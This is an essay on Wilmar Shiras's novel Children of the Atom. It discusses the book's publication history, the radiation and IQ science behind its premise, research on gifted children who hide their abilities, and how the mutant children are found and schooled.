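# Wilmar Shiras's Children of the Atom and its superintelligent children

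## The author, the premise and the stories that came before it

*Children of the Atom* is a science fiction novel that the American writer Wilmar H. Shiras (1908-1990) published in 1953. Its main characters are about fourteen years old and too intelligent for any test to measure. They are mutants because an explosion at an atomic plant exposed their parents to radiation. Each grows up apart from the others, among relatives and teachers who think the child is ordinary, difficult or, in one case, insane. A psychiatrist, Peter Welles, meets one of them by chance, a boy named Timothy Paul, and the two go looking for the others, whom Welles privately calls the Wonder Children. The children gather in a school of their own and later have to decide whether to stay in it.

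### Shiras and the making of the book

Shiras left Boston University at eighteen to marry, and she raised five children. She published her first novel, *Slow Dawning* (1946), under the name Jane Howes. It was neither science fiction nor fantasy, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Shiras, Wilmar H*. Her first science fiction story, "In Hiding", went unsubmitted for some time. Two accounts of how she came to submit it differ a little, but could easily both be true. According to Gnome Press' *Children of the Atom*, an online history of the edition, she sent it off at forty while restarting a career after the war. According to Red Jacket Press' *Wilmar Shiras*, a short biography from a later publisher of the novel, she invented stories to entertain her family, who insisted that she submit this one. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, published it in November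 1948.

Two sequels followed in the same magazine, "Opening Doors" in March 1949 and "New Foundations" in March 1950. The third story won Shiras the cover, with a painting of a little girl, which the Gnome Press history describes as close to a miracle for *Astounding*. The series then stopped, and it resumed only because Martin Greenberg, who ran the small specialist publisher Gnome Press, got Shiras to write two more parts, "Problems" and "Children of the Atom". He published all five as a novel in 1953, printing 5,000 copies at $2.75 each. The book is a fix-up, the trade's term for a novel assembled from stories first published separately, often with new material added.

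Shiras wrote the first three parts of *Children of the Atom* for magazine readers who might never see another instalment, and each is about Welles winning the trust of a hidden child. Trouble from the outside world appears only in the material she wrote for the book. She published little other science fiction, only an unrelated 1952 story about doctors who revive the recently dead and a handful more stories in the early 1970s.

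### The explosion and the dates

In *Children of the Atom*, Shiras tells the history of the disaster through Tim's grandmother, Mrs. Davis. In 1958 an explosion shook an atomic plant where staff were trying to make a new type of bomb. Nobody seemed hurt, and everyone believed the protection had worked. Two years later all the workers were dead or dying. Tim's father, who had studied "atomics", died first. His mother brought the baby home to California and died a few months after that.

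Tim was born fourteen months to the day after the explosion. The other dates can be worked out from small remarks in the stories. The advertisement with which he and Welles search for the other children asks for orphans born "c 59", and one girl answers in code that she was born in 1959 and that her parents died in 1960. Tim turns fourteen about a month before the summer holidays in "Opening Doors", so he was born around May 1959 and the explosion happened around March 1958. "In Hiding" covers several months while Tim is thirteen, so it opens in about 1972. Laskowski (2019), in *Children of the Atom by Wilmar H. Shiras*, dates the action as a whole to 1973 and counts thirty surviving children.

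For readers in 1948, the explosion was ten years in the future and the story about twenty-five. Shiras makes very little use of the future setting. Her 1973 has televised lectures, but children still deliver newspapers, type on typewriters and wait for the post, and the Wonder Children carry on nearly all their secret activities by mail.

Counting back nine months from Tim's birth shows that his mother conceived him roughly five months after the explosion. A girl named Stella, who will be fourteen in October, must have been conceived even later. Radiation from the blast itself therefore could not have reached these children in the womb, so whatever changed them must have acted through their parents' egg and sperm cells.

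### What radiation did to real children

Tim, who breeds cats as a hobby, immediately considers whether his mutation is dominant or recessive. A dominant mutation appears when a child inherits one altered copy of a gene from either parent, while a recessive one appears only when both copies are altered. Tim first reasons that his must be dominant because it appeared in the first generation. He and Elsie Lambeth, the second child Welles finds, later realize that it could be recessive, since all four of their parents were exposed to the radiation and each child might have inherited two altered copies. They decide to look for a Wonder Child with only one exposed parent to settle the question.

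It is a sensible test, but it doesn't address the main difficulty, which is that radiation damages hereditary material more or less at random. Different parents should pass on different changes, most of them harmless or harmful, and there is no reason for so many families to produce the same enormous gift. The recessive version is even less plausible, because it requires a husband and wife to suffer matching damage and other couples to repeat the coincidence.

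While Shiras was publishing the stories, the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, an American body that studied the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, was collecting evidence on the survivors' children. Its genetics programme ran from 1948 to 1953 and compared pregnancies in which one or both parents had lived through the bombing with pregnancies in a control group. *A Cohort-Type Study of Survival in the Children of Parents* reports that the programme covered about 93% of all pregnancies in the two cities that lasted 21 weeks or more, and that the children had at least one clinical examination and often two. The geneticists James Neel and William Schull published the full account as *The Effect of Exposure to the Atomic Bombs on Pregnancy Termination* (1956). In *The Children of Atomic Bomb Survivors* (1991), Neel and Schull called the project, which had continued after 1953, by far the most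 extensive exercise in genetic epidemiology anyone had undertaken.

In *The Children of Parents Exposed to Atomic Bombs*, Neel, Schull and colleagues used forty years of data to compare the survivors' children with controls on eight indicators, and found no statistically significant difference on any. Any differences were small enough for chance to explain, but the bombs could still have caused mutations. Neel and colleagues assumed that they had caused some, and used the figures to estimate the "doubling dose", the amount of radiation that would add as many new mutations as arise naturally in a generation.

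This counts against Shiras's premise, though not quite directly. The programme tested for harm and did not focus on talent, and the parents it followed had survived their exposure, whereas every worker at Shiras's plant received a fatal dose. But the damage from a larger dose would still be random. The first reassuring results came out in 1953, the same year as the novel, but according to the Gnome Press history, they had no effect on the hundreds of mutant stories that followed.

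Shiras does not really try to defend the biology. Elsie wonders whether the radiation let the children use more of their brains, Tim thinks it may be something about their glands, and Welles says he has no idea and would rather leave it for later. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Short Story Reviews* (2022) connects this vagueness with the historian Robert A. Jacobs's argument that the mere mention of radiation in early Cold War fiction signalled that anything could now happen. That seems right. Shiras uses the explosion to create a social situation in which a few dozen orphans of the same age are scattered across the country, with nobody older of their own kind to ask for advice.

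### IQ and the ceiling of a test

Welles's main instrument is the intelligence test, and the plot depends on its limits. IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", and early scores were quotients, calculated by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like an average fifteen-year-old had an IQ of 150. Modern tests instead compare people with others of their age, on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. About 9 people in 100 score above 120, and about 1 in 2,300 scores above 150.

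A group of thirty ordinary children would normally include two or three who score above 120, and only about one such group in 77 would contain anybody above 150. A score of 160 corresponds to about 1 person in 30,000, and a score of 200 to roughly 1 in 76 billion. That is many times the number of people alive, so a score of 200 has no practical meaning on a modern scale. Welles must have the older quotient in mind when he speaks of children "in the IQ 150-200 class" as merely bright.

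Every test also has a ceiling, the highest score it can give. Suppose only 1 person in 2,300 can answer the hardest questions on a test. A child who gets everything right has shown an IQ of at least 150, but the test can't measure how much higher it is. Two such children could get the same score even if they differed from each other as much as either differs from the average.

Shiras puts the Wonder Children beyond the range of existing intelligence tests. Tim at first answers so carefully that Welles estimates his IQ at about 120, the score of a bright but unremarkable pupil. Once he agrees to cooperate, he passes every "Superior Adult" test, and Welles has to accept that no existing test can measure him. Both results are only lower limits on Tim's ability, the first because he held back and the second because the tests had no harder questions. Elsie also scores off the top of the scale.

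Tim points out to Welles that someone with an IQ of 152 is as far from the average as someone with an IQ of 48, and complains that most schools do nothing for children above 120. His arithmetic is correct, since both scores are 52 points from 100, and his complaint would also apply to many real children.

### Superior minds before 1948

Shiras's readers had met superhuman characters before, and so have the Wonder Children, who read a great deal. Tim compares his position to an old story, H. G. Wells's "The Country of the Blind" (1904), and later works its title into his coded letters. In the story, a mountaineer named Nunez falls into a cut-off valley in the Andes whose people have been blind for generations. He expects his sight to make him king. But the villagers have arranged their lives around touch and hearing, they work at night when it is cool, and they see him as a clumsy man who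 raves. When he wants to marry one of them, the local doctor decides that his eyes are the trouble and proposes to cut them out. Nunez agrees out of love, but at the last moment he climbs away. The villagers, who are not especially cruel, think they are curing him, and this is what frightens Tim.

A girl named Beth Burke answers the advertisement by asking whether someone put "a mental Boomfood" in her baby bottle. This is another reference to Wells. In *The Food of the Gods* (1904), children raised on Boomfood grow into giants, and the small people's efforts to contain them nearly lead to war.

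Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) takes the superior being's side and is a much colder book. John Wainwright is a mutant genius who regards ordinary humans roughly as humans regard animals. He likes some of them, including the narrator, a devoted journalist who answers to the nickname Fido, but he kills those in his way when he thinks he needs to. He gathers others of his kind from around the world and settles them on a Pacific island, after killing the people who already live there. When the great powers send ships, the colonists destroy the island and themselves. Stapledon allows for affection between the two kinds, like a man's for a good dog, but gives them no way to share a world. Shiras's most likeable character, Tim, thinks about most people as his grandmother thinks about puppies, so Shiras knew the danger of this attitude too.

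The other two precedents ran in *Astounding*, so many readers of the November 1948 issue would have known them. In A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, serialised in 1940, humans hunt the slans, who are stronger and cleverer than they are and can read minds with golden tendrils on their heads. The hero, Jommy Cross, is nine when the hunters kill his mother, and he grows up in hiding with revenge and his father's inventions to live for. The dictator who directs the persecution turns out to be a slan, so the humans trying to exterminate the slans are secretly ruled by one. Critics call a group like this a pariah elite, meaning gifted people despised by a society they could help.

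Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore came closer to Shiras in their stories about the Baldies, most of which appeared in 1945. The Baldies are telepaths, hairless from birth, whose mutation was caused by radiation from an atomic war. They live among ordinary people, but they wear wigs, avoid the best jobs and take care not to win too much, because they expect a massacre if people ever come to fear them. A paranoid faction wants to take over, and the moderate Baldies secretly fight it because they know a mob would attack all telepaths alike.

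Shiras's children also hide, but they have no tendrils or bald heads and cannot read minds. They look like other children, so their safety depends entirely on what they say and do in front of other people. Science Fiction Ruminations sees the real departure from *Slan* in the caring, ordinary adults who learn what the children are and try to give them a better life. Wells's doctor wants to remove the eyes, whereas Shiras's doctor reaches for a hypodermic needle but puts it back in the drawer when he sees that the boy is terrified.

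## "In Hiding", 1948: how one boy conceals his intelligence

"In Hiding" (November 1948) has little action. Over several months, a psychiatrist talks to a thirteen-year-old boy, mostly in an office, on a porch and in a converted garage, and gradually finds out what the boy can do. According to Worlds Without End's *Reading the Pulps 10*, the story came first in *Astounding*'s reader poll with an average ranking of 1.54, where 1 is the highest possible. Part of its appeal is that Shiras works out in detail how a child who knows more than his teachers could get through school without anybody noticing.

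### Staying average

Tim's teacher, Miss Page, reports that he gets B "faithfully in all his work", which takes planning. Tim reads 800 to 950 words a minute and has finished everything on the open shelves of the public library, so in any history exam he might write down something the class never covered. His only history homework is to read the textbook three or four times during the year, mainly so that he knows exactly what a pupil who had read only that book would know and can leave the rest out of his answers.

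He is just as careful about speech. Even after he trusts Welles, he keeps talking like a schoolboy because he might otherwise slip in front of someone else. He never looks up how to pronounce words, so if he lets a long one slip, he will probably mispronounce it, and the mistake will protect him. When he has to play chess in person, he moves the pieces idly and lets his opponent win at least half the time. In his first years at school, he waited until the other children had begun to learn something before he admitted knowing it, and with older children he let his mouth hang open and said he didn't get it.

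Tim also takes correspondence courses from several universities. He spends the time listed in the prospectus for an average student on each course, so no university has reason to think him quick, and he has to enrol at several at once to keep busy. Within three years he has completed more than half the subjects that four universities offer.

To hide his intelligence, Tim has to know what average looks like. Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test, is easy to do badly, since a clever child may miss questions that an average child would get right. Tim has read enough about intelligence tests to avoid this. His score of about 120 also fits his B grades, whereas a much lower one might have puzzled Miss Page. He can stop watching himself only in games of strength, because he is no better at them than the other boys.

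### What he does in private

At about four, Tim felt he would burst if he could never say anything to anybody, so he started a private newspaper. It is always one page a day, made up of whatever he most wanted to say but had to keep to himself. Later he wrote to real newspapers under pen names, and at eight he sold a story. The cheque terrified him, since a small boy could hardly walk into a bank with it. He remembered a sign about banking by mail and sent the cheque to a bank across the Bay, which sent it back only because he had forgotten to endorse it. On the bank's form he gave his age as twenty-four, which he thought was awfully old, and his business as "author".

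By thirteen, Tim uses several names. He has a bank account as T. Paul. He has a post office box as Paul T. Lawrence, his real name in a different order, and gives T. Paul as a reference. As T. L. Paul, he is about to send magazines an article on a model house he has designed and built. Under the name Tim, he has pen friends all over the world, and he seeks out only those who live far away. His grandmother suspects nothing, because he kept showing her box tops he was supposedly sending in until she lost interest and left the post to him. He keeps his papers and projects in a workshop in the old garage, which has Venetian blinds at the windows, and wears the key on a chain under his shirt.

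Corresponding by post suits Tim because editors and pen friends can't see his age, so they judge only what he writes. Shiras gets carried away when she has him compose a symphony by calculating the heartbeat and breathing that go with joy or grief, and has an orchestra perform it. Science Fiction Ruminations, which likes the story, mentions its "endless descriptions of Tim's gifts". Some readers probably stop believing in him at the symphony, which is much less convincing than the box tops and the unendorsed cheque.

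### How he learned to hide, and what it costs

Adults taught Tim to hide his intelligence without meaning to. At three he told his grandmother that he could read. She thought he was lying and spanked him when he insisted. A year or so later, at the zoo, he began telling bystanders about the animals, mispronouncing words he had only seen in print. They asked him questions, and he thought he was teaching them as his grandfather taught him, until he saw that they were laughing. When he started school, his grandmother told him to do as the other children did. She meant to help him because he wasn't used to company, and he followed her advice literally.

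Tim bases a theory of envy on this and on years of watching people. He thinks people forgive someone for being good at one thing if he is bad at another, because they can still beat him at something, but that no adult can stand a child who knows more than adults do. Tim compares himself to the sighted man in "The Country of the Blind" and says that nobody will put out his eyes. Yet when Welles first asks about the fear, Tim admits that he doesn't know exactly what he is afraid of. He only knows that he must hide things, and he hopes the fear will go away when he grows up.

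The lying bothers him most. He is a serious Boy Scout who believes in the Scout Law, but every day he deceives librarians, teachers and the grandparents he loves. At nine he wrote to clergymen of every denomination to find out which church was true. Now he worries that he may have a duty to join the true one as soon as he finds it, which would give him away. He is also very lonely. He tells his pen friends only what he thinks is right for them to know, and before he met Welles he sometimes pretended that his various pen names were talking to one another.

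### Real children who hide

Shiras names the books of the American psychologist Leta Hollingworth in "New Foundations", and parts of Tim's childhood closely resemble Hollingworth's case histories. Hollingworth (1942), in *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet*, described twelve children, the only ones at that level she had found in twenty-three years of looking in and around New York. (These are the older kind of IQ score.) She observed that most children above 160 played little with others unless somebody made special arrangements for them. Of six she had known who tested above 180, five had conspicuous trouble with play when small, because they always wanted to organise a game into something complicated with a distant goal. Tim has this trouble with hide-and-seek. He wants the last child caught to be "it", since otherwise nobody has a reason to hide properly, but the other boys won't listen.

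Hollingworth also thought that very intelligent children need only two or three punishments to give up a behaviour, which is roughly what happens to Tim. She wrote about their "benign chicanery", meaning harmless trickery in self-defence, and gave the example of two pupils whose previous teachers believed they were hard of hearing. The pupils had excellent hearing but had stopped listening to drill on things they had known for years. Hollingworth was unsure how far to discourage such tricks, and wondered whether teaching these children to be candid in all company would be "educating them for self-destruction". Tim asks Welles much the same question, whether he really has to tell so many lies, and Welles says that as far as he can see, Tim does.

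Still, several of the children in Hollingworth's book didn't hide their intelligence. One boy lectured his class for up to an hour at a time, and his classmates fondly called him "Professor". Another stood up during a lesson meant for a different grade to tell the teacher that the Chinese had printed before Gutenberg.

Better evidence for deliberate concealment comes from Australia, where the education researcher Miraca Gross followed 60 young people with IQs of 160 or more for over twenty years. *Exceptionally Gifted Children* (Gross, 2006) reports that many of those rejected by classmates in their first years at school underachieved on purpose for much of their schooling. One boy, Ian, had the reading skills of a twelve-year-old just before he turned six, but he developed what he called a "camouflage vocabulary", which copied the words and grammar of his five-year-old classmates. An earlier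 article, *The pursuit of excellence or the search for intimacy?* (Gross, 1989), describes a boy named Tom who used one vocabulary at home and another at school. His school discovered his intelligence only when he became violent and a psychologist measured his IQ at above 170.

Gross calls the problem behind such behaviour a forced-choice dilemma. A gifted child can either do his best and risk losing friends his own age, or keep them by doing worse than he could. Most children never face this choice, because they can do well at school without losing their friends.

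Tim behaves in class much like many of the children Gross studied. Most of the children in her study could already read when they started school. In *The "Me" Behind the Mask*, Gross found that within four weeks more than 70% of these early readers had sharply cut back their reading in class or stopped it altogether, though they read as much as before at home. Darren, a ten-year-old at a rough inner-city school, hid his ability, his love of reading and his conscience from his gang. He told Gross that he disapproved of lies but had to tell them constantly, and he feared he would "end up not knowing who I really am". Tim's complaint is very similar, though less bleak.

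So a child could plausibly do what Tim does in the classroom, if not on the same scale. It is less clear that hiding or isolation does lasting harm. Hollingworth thought the difficulties were worst between the ages of four and nine, then eased as children gained control of their lives and found people like themselves. She had personality questionnaires from 36 boys and 19 girls who had tested at IQs between 135 and 190 as children. As adolescents, both sexes were more self-sufficient than college students or adults in general. The boys were also much less neurotic, while the girls hardly differed from other women on neuroticism. This is encouraging, but only a few of the 55 can have been near Tim's level, since Hollingworth found just twelve children above 180 in her career.

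The psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed about 1,500 gifted Californian children starting in the 1920s, looked separately at those with IQs above 170. According to Gross, 60% of the boys and 73% of the girls in this group had a reputation as solitary or "poor mixers". Terman thought most of them preferred to be alone, although he agreed with Hollingworth about the children above 180.

Gross is more pessimistic about children who get no help. Seventeen of the 60 children she studied finished school at least three years early, and all of them made close and lasting friendships. She says the pressure to underachieve eased or disappeared once they had skipped a grade. Thirty-three stayed with their own age group throughout, and several of these had serious and continuing trouble with relationships. Two needed treatment for severe depression. Gross blames the schooling, and she may be right,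 but she had no control group and the schools chose whom to move up. She says the schools preferred children with sociable interests such as sport, who might have made friends anyway.

Vanderbilt University's *Academic acceleration has no negative long-term effects on the psychological well-being* (2020) describes a different long-term study, which found no relation between how much people had been accelerated in school and their well-being at 50. The university presents this as reassurance for parents who worry about skipping grades. The finding also suggests that gifted people whose schools held them back were, on average, no unhappier by middle age. However, the participants weren't selected for an IQ above 160, so the result doesn't refute Gross.

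Gross estimated that Australia should have had about 170 children who met her criteria, and she found more than 30% of them. She noted that children who had successfully hidden their abilities might be missing from her sample. A boy like Tim, with a B average and an IQ score of 120, would never have come to her attention, so a study of this kind can't be used to estimate how many such children there are, only to describe those who hid imperfectly or for a limited time.

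### How Welles finds him out

Tim comes to Welles's attention only because Miss Page has a hunch. She has taught for more than thirty years and notices that he is tense, absent-minded and without close friends. She guesses that he has delusions of grandeur or is withdrawing from other people. She is right that something is going on, but her first guess is quite wrong and her second only partly right.

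At the first interview, Tim's answers are all suitable, but his manner is slightly off. He replies slowly and then adds a reassuring detail. When Welles asks whether he sees pictures in the cracks on the ceiling, Tim says he sometimes does, and in clouds too, and that a boy named Bob saw one like a hippo last week. Welles feels that Tim added the remark about Bob on purpose.

Welles then brings out the Rorschach cards, a set of inkblots, and asks Tim what he sees in them. Tim can fake an intelligence test because he knows roughly which questions an ordinary boy would miss. An inkblot has no right answer to avoid, and he has no idea what ordinary boys see in one. The library keeps its books on the subject on closed shelves. So he says "I don't know" to nearly everything, until Welles warns that he will have to mark him a failure. Tim gives in and answers. Afterwards Welles goes through the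 cards again, explaining what other people have seen, and Tim is visibly relieved when one of his own answers turns out to be common. Welles learns from this that the boy is frightened and hiding something, but not what.

Welles next brings out a needle and tells Tim the injection will relax him. Tim is terrified, and once the needle is back in the drawer he explains that he hates needles. The lie is exposed that afternoon, when Mrs. Davis mentions that her grandson takes his cold shots twice a year without flinching, and Tim comes in and overhears her. When Welles gently asks what the real trouble was, Tim asks whether the drug was pentothal, an anaesthetic that psychiatrists of the period also used to get patients talking. Tim was afraid of what he might say, and by explaining his fear he shows that he knows far more than a boy of thirteen should.

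Tim's cat breeding reveals more of what he is hiding. He has crossed his grandmother's Siamese with black Persians. The first kittens were all black and short-haired, because both traits are dominant, but each also carried a hidden gene for Siamese colouring and another for long hair. If two such cats mate, each kitten has a one-in-four chance of Siamese colouring and the same chance of long hair, so about one in sixteen will have both. Some of the others will look like pure Siamese but carry the gene for long hair. If two of these mate, about one kitten in four should have long hair.

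Welles offers to buy one of the lookalikes as a pet. When Tim refuses, Welles begins to understand that Tim needs the cats a breeder would think worthless. Tim then unlocks the workshop and shows him a mother that looks like an ordinary Siamese, with three kittens, one of them long-haired. He says he read about it somewhere, his usual excuse, but later admits he worked it out himself. The long-haired kitten was always going to be a risk because he wanted his grandmother to have it.

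For the next two months Welles sees Tim every week, turns up at ball games and buys him sodas, but learns almost nothing. Then Tim says he would like to do Welles's job, and Welles tells him that anyone who wants to be a psychiatrist must first be a patient. Tim talks freely about his early childhood for one session, then tells him nothing important for another month. Eventually he learns that Welles has told Miss Page there is nothing to worry about, and that his own grandmother believes the school is paying for the visits. Welles has kept the secret from the two adults most entitled to ask, and has worked without pay. Tim can check this, and it finally persuades him to trust Welles and ask if he may call him Peter.

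Patience works better than testing in the story because a test can only record the answers Tim decides to give, and he is better at choosing answers than Welles is at seeing through them. Pentothal, though not a reliable truth serum, might have made him reveal more, but he would never have come back willingly, and he would have had proof that adults were as dangerous as he feared. Once he trusts Welles, he brings out the manuscripts, the model house and the breeding records himself. He also takes the intelligence tests honestly, but they add very little because he passes them all.

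Welles is kind but not entirely straightforward. He leaves a book on the Rorschach test beside Tim's chair to see whether the boy will pick it up. Later, to learn about Tim's parents, he tells Mrs. Davis that he is making a statistical survey of well-adjusted children. He deceives her to protect Tim's secret, though, and that same day he tells Tim what he has learned.

### The loyal dog

Welles has learned that Tim's parents were exposed to the explosion and that there may be others like Tim. Tim is overjoyed, and says that even if he outgrows Welles, he won't have to be lonely. Neither of them had dared to say before that Tim might outgrow him. Welles now sees that he may have helped Tim find the people who will replace him, and that he could end up outside, "among the puppies". Tim notices his expression and assures him that he was Tim's first friend and always will be.

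Welles believes Tim and is content. He imagines Tim and the others as adults who could "control the world if they chose", and himself as Tim's friend, secure "as a loyal dog, loved by a good master, is never cast out". Those are almost the last words of the story, and Shiras seems to mean them as a happy ending. At the first interview, Welles had a syringe and professional authority, and Tim was shaking in front of him. By the end, Welles expects Tim to have all the power and has no plan for limiting it. He is relying on Tim's gratitude and good character, so he is safe only as long as Tim stays good, and he has no say in whether that happens.

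The story gives him some grounds for confidence. When Mrs. Davis wanted to destroy Tim's first five crossbred kittens, he begged for their lives, then mowed lawns and built footstools to pay for their food. But she also cheerfully tells Welles that many of the later kittens are black and short-haired, "and these we destroy". Mrs. Davis is kind and loves cats, and Tim has told Welles that he feels about most people the way she feels about puppies.

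## The later stories, 1949-1953: from hiding to living among others

### The advertisement

"Opening Doors" begins with Tim and Welles going to the post office to collect the first replies to an advertisement they have placed in newspapers and magazines across the country. Tim's text reads "Orphans, b c 59, i q three star plus", where b stands for born and c for circa. Most readers will take it for nonsense. If anyone asks, Welles can say that as a psychologist he wanted to see what answers a nonsense advertisement would get.

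Of the seven letters that arrive, four are from strangers who suspect something to do with child actors, adoption or sex, or who collect odd advertisements. The other three are from Wonder Children, and they are careful too. Jay Worthington says only that he is reading the advertisement out on his short-wave radio every hour and takes a personal interest in it. Beth Burke mentions being "in the dark", so Tim takes her letter into a closet, where luminous writing shows up between the typed lines. Marie Heath sends a string of words such as door, head, tooth and fish. Each is the meaning of a Hebrew letter's name, so "door" is daleth, or d, and "head" is resh, or r. Hebrew letters also serve as numerals, which lets her write dates. Her message has no vowels and ends "lnly", which Tim reads at once as "lonely".

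An advertisement can only reach children who see it and dare to answer. Welles has therefore also hired a detective agency to trace the children of everyone exposed to the explosion, and the agency finds Elsie Lambeth and Stella Gates. Its first list has nineteen names. One of them, Elsie, is in an asylum, and Welles leaves for the airport straight away.

### How the others hide

Unlike Tim, who hides by resembling other children, Elsie hides by seeming so disturbed that no one expects her to make sense. Her tantrums were real at first. At three she kept running away to the library, and she smashed the furniture when her aunt came to fetch her. She refused to go to kindergarten. Students at the local junior college smuggled her into lectures, where she told the instructors that they didn't know what they were talking about. Her aunt and uncle took her to the asylum shortly before she turned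 six.

About a year later a new director, Mark Foxwell, offered her weekly trips to the library in return for good behaviour. She read about psychology and how to bring up children, saw how foolish she had been, and could not think what to do. If she recovered, she would have to go back to her aunt and uncle and to school, in a town where everyone would think her odd whatever she did. So she deliberately went on sulking and throwing tantrums, and refused every test. She wrote poems, three novels and a play about Cicero, all in an alphabet of her own. She tells Welles that she is sane and "could have proved it any time these past five years".

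Elsie's disguise gives her more time to read than Tim has, but she has spent more than seven years in an institution and has no friends her own age. Science Fiction Ruminations doubts that an asylum would be so full of kind people. A more realistic asylum would have made her choice look much worse.

Jay, whom Welles visits in "New Foundations", hardly has to hide. A historian named John Curtis and his wife adopted him as a baby, and they live in a university town where people like bright boys. Everybody assumes that Jay is clever because of his upbringing. He hides only that he is also James Vernon Worth, the author of three admired biographies. If people knew, they would say that Curtis had written them. Curtis, who is blind, liked the first one so much that he dictated a letter to the author, and Jay took it down. Jay badly wants to join the school but won't leave Curtis, so Welles thinks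 of hiring the Curtises as teachers.

Stella lives with an uncle, an aunt and four noisy cousins, who think she only pretends to read her books on ancient history. Their mistake protects her, because it keeps them from suspecting how much she knows. She hides her notes on Egyptian religion and Persian grammar under a floorboard. As Estelle Starrs she has published poems and two novels, and her publisher is keeping the money until she grows up. But she has had nobody to test her ideas on. After feeling a thrill in front of an Egyptian inscription in a museum, she concluded that she had lived in Egypt in an earlier life, since she could think of no other reason why she differed so much from her cousins.

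Beth keeps quiet. Adults call her shy or anti-social, and other children forget that she is there, which leaves her free to watch them. She is the secret author of the Scatterlees, the most popular comic strip in America. She invented the family because she had only grandparents and wanted brothers and sisters. When she reaches the school, she worries that she will be too happy to need the Scatterlees, and she hates the thought of letting them die.

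The children have to hide less when adults already have an explanation for them. Adults attribute Jay's abilities to Curtis's teaching and Stella's strange books to affectation. Tim's family has no such explanation, so he has to seem average at everything. But the wrong explanation also denies the children credit, and Jay can't even enjoy his uncle's praise openly.

### The school and who runs it

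The school is Tim's idea, though his grandmother believes it is partly hers. In "Opening Doors", Mrs. Davis invites the two doctors to her house and says that she and her husband have "pumped" Tim about the doctors' plans. She understands that they hope to teach children a little above the average. She offers them land for a dollar a year, buildings and guaranteed salaries. She also suggests a great architect Tim has mentioned, Paul T. Lawrence, who is actually Tim. The doctors had no definite plans, and Foxwell is furious at being pushed around by a boy that size. He complains that they don't even know what Tim is doing, but Welles thinks it an honour to be managed by him.

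Tim intends the school to make hiding easier, not to end it. If people know it as a school for clever children, he says, its pupils can "pretend to be about 150 instead of 100". He would even let in a few children who really are at that level, partly so that the others have somebody to copy in public.

In "Problems", written for the 1953 book, the school opens in prefabricated houses because the children won't wait for Tim's buildings. Officially they study first-year algebra, English and elementary social science, and they write reports on this work in a notebook for reporters and visitors to look through. In fact they watch televised university lectures for three hours every morning, though they already know most of the material, and spend the afternoons on their own projects. They produce a school newspaper called "Not-A-New", a name meant to remind them to put nothing really new in it.

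The adults keep control of safety. The children must sign a book when they leave the grounds, and nobody may experiment without the approval of Mr. Gerrold, the young science teacher. Foxwell specifically rules out rockets. Gerrold's oversight makes sense because he still knows more than the children about laboratory work, which they have had little chance to practise, though he may not stay ahead of them for long.

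The adults also listen to the children through a recorder in the hall, and the children know that the doctors sometimes play back the recordings. When somebody starts playing nasty tricks, Gerrold connects the recorder to the light switch so that it runs whenever the hall is lit. Apparently nobody tells the children about this change. Miss Page, who now works at the school, asks coldly whether it is fair to spy on them. Welles refuses to put recorders in the bedrooms but sees no harm in listening to the hall.

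One of the first things the adults hear this way is Tim proposing at a meeting that the group master the essentials of every branch of knowledge and work out how they fit together. The adults are awestruck, and Mr. Curtis says the children will change the course of history. Then Beth and Stella run up to ask if they can build a roller-skating rink.

The children ask permission, and mostly they obey. Tim wants the adults there because he thinks the children lack experience and need somebody to keep them on the right track. But the adults' authority depends on him continuing to think so. Foxwell sees this early. On the night of Mrs. Davis's offer, he sells his hospital to join the school and admits that Tim is miles ahead of the adults and probably always will be, though he would "like to pretend we're the bosses for a few months yet."

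### Intelligence and goodness

That same evening Welles asks Foxwell to imagine minds like these combined with greed or "a lust for power", or with such a sense of superiority that they see other people as Yahoos, the brutish humans in *Gulliver's Travels*. Foxwell says he is afraid to think what the children will be like as adults. This is a change from "In Hiding", where Welles was content to trust Tim as a loyal dog trusts a good master.

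At the start of "Problems", Tim argues that such intelligent children will see when something is wrong with them and will know that Welles can help, so of course they will be glad of his help. Welles answers that intelligent people have at least as many problems as anyone else and are "often worse at solving them". He says that Elsie and Stella improved quickly because they were eager for help, and that another child might refuse it.

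Welles bases this on the ideas of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, whose follower he is. He explains to the children in "New Foundations" that the intellect seeks truth while the will seeks whatever seems good in some way. A boy may take a pie because it is a good pie, even though taking it is wrong. On this view a person can reason well and still want the wrong things, and making him cleverer won't necessarily help. Welles combines this with the psychologist Carl Jung's division of the mind into thinking, feeling, sensation and intuition. He treats Jung's "feeling" as roughly what Aquinas meant by the will, and believes that everyone must develop all four functions.

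Aristotle and Aquinas also give the children practice arguing. Aquinas sets out objections to his own position and answers them one by one. Elsie enjoys this so much that she turns his *Summa Theologica* into sonnets, with an objection in the first eight lines of each and the answer in the last six. When Stella explains her theory about Egypt, Welles tells her she has worked it out intelligently but he doesn't believe it. He suggests she wanted to escape from her cousins and mistook a thrill for a memory. Then he hands her Aristotle in Greek and English and tells her to argue against him as hard as she can.

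The teaching is good but not neutral. By the time Fred arrives, most of the others share Welles's views on God and free will, and they gang up on Fred, a materialist. Shiras rarely gives the opposing side a good speaker. Science Fiction Ruminations calls the philosophical debates "half-baked", which is a fair description of some of them.

### Fred

Fred has lived with a series of foster families whom the state paid to keep him. People knew he was bright, and he seems to think they liked nothing else about him. Soon after he comes to the school, someone begins letting out the dogs and Tim's cats. Someone also takes Beth's comic strip out of the mail and hides it behind a bookcase, and someone turns up Elsie's home-made incubator until the eggs cook. One Saturday, while all the children are out, a caller with a muffled voice reports that a pupil has died in a car crash. The adults spend a terrible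 afternoon before they realize this is another trick.

They are bad at working out who is responsible. They consider Elsie because of her temper, Stella because she likes mystery, and even Max, a poor boy who supported his grandmother and has made a fortune from a board game about the cost of raising a family. When Fred's name comes up, Gerrold says that Fred, of all boys, must see how petty the tricks are. Gerrold is repeating Tim's mistake of believing that a clever enough person will see that something is wrong and therefore won't do it.

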